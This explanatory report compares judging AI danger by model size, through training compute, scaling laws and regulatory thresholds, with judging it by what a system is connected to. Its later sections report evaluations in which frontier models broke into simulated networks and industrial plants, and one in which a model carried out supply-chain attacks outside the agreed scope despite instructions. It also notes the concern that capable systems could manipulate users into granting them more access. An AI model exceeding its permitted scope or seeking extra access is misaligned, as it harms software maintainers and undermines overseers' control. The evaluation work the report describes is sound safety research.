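# Judging the danger of an AI system by its size and by what it is connected to

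## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who assess the danger of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tend to start from either its size or its connections. Size means how many adjustable numbers the model contains or how much computation went into training it. Connections are the equipment, accounts and networks the system can operate. Regulators, hospital safety officers and grid operators all have to decide how much caution a system deserves, and the two starting points can lead them to opposite answers.

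The US Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote into federal regulations a class of device that reads a patient's glucose level, calculates an insulin dose and commands a connected infusion pump to deliver it. The software that does this can be very small. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot study in which Pryor and colleagues gave six adults with type 1 diabetes a controller built on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data. The network took up 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the earlier version, and 99 per cent of its small dose commands came within 0.0317 units of insulin of the original algorithm's. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports another pilot,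 in which a neural-network controller kept glucose in the target range 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for the established algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation. Pilots of this kind are too small to establish safety.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Suppose one runs in a sandbox, where it has no internet access but can write and run programs on a test machine, and its developer reads the output. The model doesn't control any pumps or circuit breakers, but it may contain a great deal of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

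Which of the two deserves more caution? A wrong dose goes straight into a patient's body, and the FDA lists inappropriate drug delivery, latent software flaws and lost communication with the pump among the device's risks. A sandboxed model is harmless only as long as the sandbox contains it and nobody does harm by acting on its output, and in 2026 AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much size predicts and how well sandboxes work, and partly about what "dangerous" should mean.

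### Four combinations

Size and connection can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Isolated | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A chess program on a phone with no network connection | An insulin controller that commands a patient's pump |
| **Large** | A frontier model under test on a machine with no internet access | A hospital assistant, built on a frontier model, that enters prescriptions |

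Few people would dispute that the chess program can't hurt anyone or that the prescribing assistant calls for care. They would disagree about whether the insulin controller is more dangerous than the model under test, because judging by connection ranks the controller higher and judging by size ranks it lower. Real systems also fall between these categories. For example, a coding assistant may have access to a company's files but not to the internet.

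### Models, systems and the two meanings of size

A model is the trained numbers and the code that turn an input into an output. A system is a model together with the software, devices, data, people and rules around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no common distinction between models and systems, and they call on regulators to provide one.

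The distinction matters because size is a property of the model, but the system determines what the model is connected to. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The same model may sit in a sandbox at a university and control a water pump elsewhere, and an assessor cannot tell which by testing the model alone.

The size of an AI model can mean its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, or its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Heim and Koessler, one NVIDIA A100, a processor for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, about what 53,000 A100s could perform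 in a week at that speed. Training compute rises with the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a smaller model trained on much more data may use more compute than a larger one.

In this report, a small model is a language model with fewer than about 30 billion parameters, or a far smaller narrow predictor or controller. An 11 Kb network holds at most some thousands of parameters, so a 20-billion-parameter language model is at least about a million times larger, yet both count as small. "Frontier" describes capability rather than size. Frontier models have generally been large, but Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement after initial training and extra computation during use, and less from larger models alone.

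### What a system can reach

A capability is what a model can do when given the means. The means are affordances, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, define as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available to it. Internet access is an example. An effector is the thing through which a system's output changes the outside world, such as a pump, a circuit breaker or a payment account. FDA's *Product Classification* describes the pump in the insulin example as designed to receive commands from an external dosing system, execute them and confirm them. A connected system is one whose output reaches effectors in a hospital, a power grid or another critical service.

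A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a stated way. FDA allows the dosing controller to command only pumps that the agency has cleared for outside control, and to take glucose readings only from cleared monitors, unless the agency finds another device suitable. The controller might be able to drive some other pump, but it has no permission to do so.

Authors use "capability" and "affordance" differently, which can mislead readers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents (systems that pursue goals through tools with little supervision), uses "capability" for the actions a system can carry out with its tools, such as searching the internet, and "affordance" for the system's components and design. Cutting off internet access therefore removes a capability in that framework's terms, but in the terms of Stix and colleagues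 it removes an affordance and leaves the model's capability unchanged. When a safety document states that a system "lacks the capability" to do something, the reader has to find out whether the model cannot do it or whether nobody has connected the tool. If the tool is only unconnected, connecting it can quickly make the assurance false.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside it, usually by limiting its access to the internet and to files. An interlock is a separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous action even if the controlling software commands it. For example, a microwave oven's door switch cuts the power even if there is time left on the timer. A fixed hourly limit on insulin inside the pump would be an interlock if the controller could not change it. If the limit were part of the controller's own code, a single fault could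 both cause an overdose and disable the protection against it.

### Risk, averages and worst cases

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. The harm may be deaths, injuries, economic damage or disruption. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives an average loss, or expected value. An average can leave out a lot of information, as some invented figures show.

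| System (invented figures) | Chance of failure in a year | Deaths per failure | Average deaths a year | A very bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 pumps that fail independently | 1 in 1 million for each pump | 1 | 0.1 | 2 or 3 deaths |
| One sandboxed frontier model | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 deaths |
| 100,000 pumps with one shared fault | 1 in 1 million for all at once | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 deaths |

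The independent pumps have ten times the average loss of the frontier model. But the frontier model has the worse worst case, because it carries a remote chance of catastrophe, while the independent pumps would kill three or more people in a single year only about once in 6,500 years. An insurer with many similar risks may reasonably use the average, and a government that has to rule out disasters it could not recover from may reasonably use the worst case.

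The last row changes only how the pumps fail. Their average loss is still 0.1 deaths a year, but a single fault, such as a bad software update, now makes every pump fail in the same way at the same time. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The pumps now have the same worst case as the frontier model and are ten times more likely than the frontier model to reach it. A small model's worst case is small when it runs in one device but may be large when it runs in 100,000, and its parameter count and training compute are the same either way.

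Regulators in other industries have tended to look at the whole spread of outcomes. Koessler and colleagues note that risk limits for deaths more often consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity than of a single expected value. Analysts plot these pairs on an F/N diagram, with the number of fatalities on one axis and their frequency on the other. Some limits are very strict, such as the US aviation limit that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet produce estimates of that quality for AI, and Koessler and colleagues call current ones highly unreliable. Assessors therefore rely instead on things they can observe, such as size and connections, so it matters which of these they trust.

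### Three positions

One position is that greater scale makes an AI system more dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm through misuse or by pursuing the wrong objectives. People also rely on these models more widely, so their failures do more damage.

Others hold that danger comes from integration, because a model harms nobody until its output reaches something that can act. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. California's governor, Newsom, leaned toward this view when he vetoed a bill on large models. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialised models may prove equally or more dangerous.

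The remaining view is that danger depends on both the system's size and what it is connected to. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which a system has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions for a malfunction to end in loss of control. Removing any one of these reduces the harm the same malfunction can do.

The published positions are closer than the slogans suggest. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, which they leave partly to other regulation. Stix and colleagues concentrate on connections largely because researchers understand too little about which capabilities lead to loss of control, while operators can restrict connections today. The remaining dispute is whether connection is independent of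 capability. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate badly informed users into granting it further affordances and permissions. That would make isolation less reliable as models become more capable and strengthen the case for watching scale, whereas the case for watching connections is stronger if sandboxes and permissions hold against very capable models.

### Two claims inside one question

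The comparison between the insulin controller and the sandboxed model runs together two claims. The size claim is that size alone predicts danger. The comparison claim is that small connected systems are riskier than large sandboxed ones. It is tempting to treat evidence against the size claim as evidence for the comparison claim, but they can be true or false separately, as long as "predicts" means a tendency. (If size settled the danger of every single system, the comparison claim would have to be false. Heim and Koessler assert only a correlation.)

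The size claim and the comparison could both be true. Danger might rise with size among systems that have similar connections, while sandboxes work so well that a large model inside one is safer than a small model connected to a pump. Both could be false if size is a poor guide to danger and small connected systems are the safer group because engineers surround them with interlocks while sandboxes leak. The size claim could be true and the comparison false if the most capable models are also the ones that escape their sandboxes. The comparison could be true and size nearly useless for judging danger if harm depends only on the effectors a system controls.

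The two claims also require different evidence. Testing the size claim requires measurements across many models to see whether capability and harm rise with parameters or compute. Testing the comparison claim requires failure records from hospitals and grids, and trials of how well sandboxes contain the models inside them. The comparison also has no definite answer until someone chooses whether to compare average or worst-case losses. A safety officer rarely needs a general answer, because they are deciding about two particular systems with known connections.

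### The order of judgement

For general-purpose models, Koessler and colleagues recommend training compute as an initial filter, tests of capability as the main trigger for safety measures, and estimates of risk as the ideal basis for decisions once they become reliable. A judge who also has to deal with pumps and circuit breakers needs more than this, since an 11 Kb controller would never set off the filter. A fuller order would be:

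1. Record the model's parameter count and training compute, and ask what they predict about its capabilities.
2. Separate the dangers that grow with those capabilities from the dangers that a small model can cause just as well.
3. List every effector that the system's output can reach, including through people who act on its advice, and the permissions attached to each.
4. Find out how similar systems have failed in the same kind of hospital or grid, and whether one fault could strike many units at once.
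5. Test the sandbox and the interlocks against the capabilities of the model they are supposed to contain.
6. Compare the systems twice, by average loss and by worst case, and where the rankings differ, state which one decided the matter and why.

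## What a model's parameter count and training compute predict

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the number of parameters and the amount of text they trained on, and anyone can easily estimate the training compute from those figures. The estimate helps predict danger only if more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. The first of these relationships is the strongest and the last is the weakest.

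### Calculating training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, over a very large body of text. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the errors smaller. The number of operations this takes is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, show where the 6 comes from. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. The formula ignores the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to one another, since these add little when passages are short.

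Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or "experts". According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

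6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama used 11.5 times as much training compute, so which model is larger depends on the measure. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same formula to other open models, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the figures for some older ones.

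| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.325 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
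| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Trinity Large has fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and used less compute. Qwen3-8B would fit on a good home computer.

The compute used to train a mixture-of-experts model depends on how many parameters are active for each token, which is 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying by all 671 billion of its parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which is eighteen times too high and would put the model above Llama. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker points out that regulations do not say how to treat these models, and she recommends counting the training of every expert. The formula with 37 billion already does that, because different tokens pass through different experts and each expert's operations are counted when it is used.

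### From compute to prediction error

The prediction error, or loss, is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. Researchers have found that it falls in a regular way as models and data grow. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a widely used form of this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss, L, is the sum of three terms. The first, E, is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second shrinks as the number of parameters (N) increases, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens (D) increases, so a developer who increases only N or only D soon gains very little.

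The best-known constants come from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022): E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They describe the text and the model design that DeepMind used at the time, and nobody should use them to forecast a current model. They do show how the law behaves. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, the sum is

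L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.34 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.165 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 14 per cent, taking the geometric average.

| Model | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.246 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.165 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.046 | 0.083 | 1.82 |

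Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used almost the same compute, but its predicted loss is higher because DeepMind trained it on too little text. Llama 3.1 used about 67 times as much compute as Chinchilla, and its predicted loss is only 0.12 lower. Llama's actual loss differs from this prediction because Meta used other data and divided the text into tokens differently. Returns to compute diminish steeply on this measure, although a small drop in loss may still make a model much more capable.

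Even in 2022, the scaling law did not settle how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. For a model with a trillion parameters, one of DeepMind's methods of fitting the law gave an optimum of 26.5 trillion training tokens, and another gave 94.1 trillion.

Developers now deliberately depart from the recommended balance. A model's running cost depends on its parameter count and not on how long it trained, so developers can save money by training a small model for far longer than recommended. Meta did this with its smaller Llama 3 models and reports that they outperform models trained at the recommended balance that cost the same to run. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, of 66.5 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 63.9 per cent for the first-generation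 LLaMA 65B. The newer model has an eighth of the parameters but used about 30 per cent more training compute, so the two models' scores follow the order of their training compute, not their parameter counts.

Training compute predicts loss well when the design, data and training method stay the same, but the prediction weakens quickly when they change. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B reached nearly the same loss on a common set of test texts (0.548 and 0.542 bits per byte), although their training compute differed by a factor of 11.5.

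### From prediction error to capability

An assessor needs to know whether a model can do things that could cause harm, such as finding a flaw in a hospital's network or planning a synthesis. The loss doesn't measure these abilities directly, because it is the model's average prediction error over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with either.

Forecasters predict test scores from compute in two steps. They predict the model's loss from compute, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into the share of questions the model gets right. The curve is flat while the model is guessing, then rises, and flattens again near the top score. Meta used a method of this kind for Llama 3, and its forecast for a set of school science questions was slightly below the largest model's actual score. Scores within a model family usually rise with compute. On MMLU, the finished Llama 3 models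 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3 per cent.

The S-shaped curve is also why this link can fail without warning. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The skill at each step has improved steadily, but someone who watches only completed tasks sees little progress for a long time and then a jump. Heim and Koessler make the same point about tests that accept only an exact answer. They add that a smoother measure could in principle give advance notice, though finding the right one is difficult. Dangerous tasks such as a network intrusion tend to have many steps, so a forecaster would need to measure the steps separately.

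Other prediction failures are unrelated to how the test is scored. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues list cases in which performance stops improving while the loss continues to fall, and tests on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B had nearly the same loss, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in mathematics and coding.

### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler describe the connection between capability and harm as highly contextual. The harm depends partly on conditions outside the model, including whether a skill such as hacking helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse the model, and how well a society can absorb an attack.

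Greater capability can lower some risks. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick, but people also rely on it for more important work. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. A hospital that replaces a weak prescribing assistant with a strong one might see fewer wrong doses per thousand prescriptions but more harm, if its doctors stop checking the prescriptions.

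The compute figure also doesn't reflect safety training. In a hypothetical example from Hooker, a compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even though only one has been trained to refuse harmful requests.

A direct test of whether training compute predicts dangerous capabilities would compare compute with scores on dangerous-capability tests across many models. Heim and Koessler cite no such comparison, and their evidence linking loss to capability concerns performance on tasks in general. It is reasonable to expect a model that improves at chemistry and programming in general to improve at their dangerous uses, but that is an inference, and it doesn't establish how much compute a particular danger requires.

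A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much compute but did not appear to pose a different kind of risk from earlier models. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, because these need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models and the quality of the data matters much more to what they can do.

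### What has loosened the chain

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six every year. If a capability took 10²⁵ operations to reach in 2023, it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026 at the slower rate and about 4.6 × 10²² at the faster one. The second figure is below the training compute of most of the small open models that *UberWeb* lists.

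A single pair of models gives a poor estimate of the yearly rate of this progress. DeepSeek-V3 nearly tied with Llama 3.1 and appeared only five months later, but part of the gap in their training compute reflects Meta's caution rather than the state of the art. Meta chose a conventional design over a mixture of experts because it wanted stable training.

Better data can also improve a model's scores without more compute. The *Observational Scaling Laws* table includes two very small models trained with almost the same compute, about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. BLOOM-560M scored 24 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, and solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems in a programming test. Microsoft's phi-1.5, trained mostly on synthetic text written in the style of a textbook, scored 44 per cent on MMLU and solved 34 per cent of the programming problems. LLaMA 65B solved only 23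 per cent of them, despite using more than 450 times as much compute as phi-1.5. LLaMA 65B was still well ahead on general knowledge, so good data produced a narrow skill with little compute but did not replace scale everywhere.

Synthetic text often comes from a larger model. Training a smaller "student" model on the output of a more capable "teacher" is called distillation. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models, and DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to improve DeepSeek-V3. The student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training, but the formula counts only the student's own compute. Llama 3 8B used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of what its teacher used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation and fine-tuning as ways for developers to stay below a regulatory threshold. It includes fine-tuning (further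 training of a finished model for a particular purpose) because this typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

The last of these changes happens after training, so the training figure doesn't include the computation it uses. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and submit the best. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Generating each token takes about 2 × N operations, so an 8-billion-parameter model can make about fifty attempts with the computation that Llama 3.1 405B uses for one. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, but someone with twenty designs for a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory.

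Heim and Koessler report estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so such an increase equals roughly one to two years of growth. They expected that these changes would not let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models.

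Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI models, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was nevertheless the stronger model on most tests. OpenAI has not published either figure, so the finding is an estimate. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses Epoch's figures of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. By those figures, GPT-5 took about three times the compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and less than twice that of Llama 3.1 405B, which was far less capable than GPT-5. GPT-5 did not leap over orders of magnitude of compute, so it is consistent with Heim and Koessler's expectation as they stated it. But it may contradict a simpler claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an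 article written when GPT-4 was a current model. The article defended thresholds on the ground that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. If Epoch is right, that stopped being true when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have adopted them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon be outdated, and that no government has explained why it chose its number. She would instead adjust the threshold each year to the distribution of new models and combine it with an index of several performance measures.

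Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. She notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and that on a public leaderboard more and more models above 13 billion parameters lose to the best model below that line. But BLOOM learned from only about 0.37 trillion tokens, so by the formula it used about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly half as much as Llama 3 8B. Her example of Falcon 180B, which she says loses to Llama 3 8B, is better because Falcon also used more compute. It trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the smaller model's total. On the leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters also rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years, though some developers may have trained with the leaderboard in mind.

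Heim and Koessler accept most of the premises but reject the conclusion, because they want to use compute only as a first filter before capability tests. Compute has practical advantages over the alternatives for this purpose. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and a company that rents out processors can check it without seeing the model. Developers also can't easily avoid the filter by using less compute, because doing so without changing anything else produces a worse model. The filter mostly spares small firms, since 10²⁵ operations cost around $7 million on an optimistic estimate of rental prices.

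A filter can fail by stopping harmless models or by letting dangerous ones through, and the second failure is more serious. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations subjects GPT-4 and GPT-5 to closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler would want, and Llama 3.1 405B as well. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the threshold because its training used a third of that compute. However, it outscored Llama in mathematics and coding, so it also deserved scrutiny if Llama's abilities warranted it.

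Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. Lowering the filter to 10²⁴ would catch DeepSeek-V3, but it would also catch Trinity Large and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and many more developers would have to report. As algorithms improve, the regulator has to keep choosing between missing capable models and examining a growing number of ordinary ones.

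It has also become less certain that outsiders can check compute. Rahman simulated a developer who spreads training across many sites, each too small to register under the strictest current proposal, and links them by ordinary internet connections. He estimates that about $31 million of hardware would be enough to do the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations in one data centre, though the resulting model would be only as good as one that used 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations efficiently. The simulation extrapolates from smaller training runs, and nobody has shown that a developer has evaded a threshold this way.

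Events since 2024 support Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds, because small models have kept improving and computation after the main training run now matters a great deal. But no better first filter has emerged. Her performance index requires a finished model to test, so regulators cannot use it to decide which training runs to watch, and her moving threshold still depends partly on compute. Heim and Koessler's narrower claim is therefore better supported than her prediction that thresholds will fail, provided that regulators move the threshold and look below it for models that score unusually well for their compute.

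That argument applies to regulators, who need to know about a model before it exists. A hospital safety officer or grid operator is usually choosing a finished product, so compute's main advantage, its early availability, matters little to them. They can test the model on the tasks that worry them, with the tools and number of attempts it will have in use, and ask the supplier whether a larger model was used to train it. The scaling laws don't apply at all to a narrow device such as the 11 Kb insulin controller, because they describe language models' prediction error on text, which has no bearing on whether a controller gives the right dose.

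## Which dangers grow with model size and which do not

A hospital or grid operator can't tell from general test scores which harms a model could cause, and the evidence differs greatly from one harm to the next. Recent frontier models have become much better at breaking into computer networks, while models small enough to run on a home computer can already write persuasive political messages and imitate voices. The evidence on biological weapons is thin and partly contradictory. On accidents, larger models tend to know more, but they don't reliably resist people who try to trick them.

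Developers keep the parameters of closed models private and rarely disclose how many there are. When a new closed model outperforms the last one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size. Results across generations therefore show what happens as capability grows, but isolating the effect of size requires tests on models of known size, most of which are open-weight.

### Breaking into computer networks

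The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model being tested starts with access to the network and tries to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

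In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

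The two versions of Mythos Preview are better evidence about size than the comparison with Opus, and they suggest that a model can become considerably more dangerous without growing. The newer version was a later checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved after more training, and such copies normally have the same number of parameters. It succeeded six times and the earlier version three, though with only ten attempts by AISI for each, that difference could be chance. But the later version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete.

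AISI has since built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on this network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Jumps in success rate like this are typical of tasks with many steps.

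The conditions favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

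### How quickly the skill spreads

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block them, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this once people have downloaded it. Users can also often remove an open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models catch up with closed ones to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight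 model at its release but lagged behind the US frontier.

A short delay can still mean a large difference in skill, because Mythos Preview appeared only two months after Opus 4.6. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. If they do, cost is unlikely to hold attackers back. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did worse than the other three.

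Some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are large. AISI estimated how soon a dangerous skill reaches people whom no developer can supervise, but its estimate doesn't show that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out a long attack.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026 AISI reported on a simulated security exercise it had given three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It counted how often they attacked software outside the agreed scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly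 what was in scope.

These rates reflect both willingness and skill, since a model that attempts an attack and fails doesn't complete it. AISI also says the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. However, AI agents under test had already broken into real organisations that year, so the behaviour isn't confined to simulations.

In OpenAI's own tests, the newer model, Astra, committed serious violations less often than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. Yet Astra completed more unsanctioned attacks than Sol in AISI's exercise. An assessor who knew only that Astra was the more capable model could not have predicted both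 results.

### Attacks on industrial equipment

Factories, waterworks and power stations run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Attackers have found it easier to get into these systems than to do damage with them. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky, whose findings appear in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), argue that few attackers know the machinery well enough to do damage. Almost anyone can send a command to an industrial controller, but it takes years in an industry to learn which command will wreck the plant. One piece of malware aimed at Israeli water plants could copy itself to new machines, but its developers had never finished the part meant to do the damage.

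If knowledge is the obstacle, this danger should grow with model size, because small models such as phi-1.5 lack broad knowledge more than anything else. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving models of different known sizes the same industrial target.

Capable models got far in the tests that exist. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested frontier models on an isolated replica of a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices and a robotic arm, and told them only the boundaries of the network. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight of the firm's objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. One model went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, but they often found another route. They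 relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' ordinary functions, so much of what they exploited was poor security that an operator could fix.

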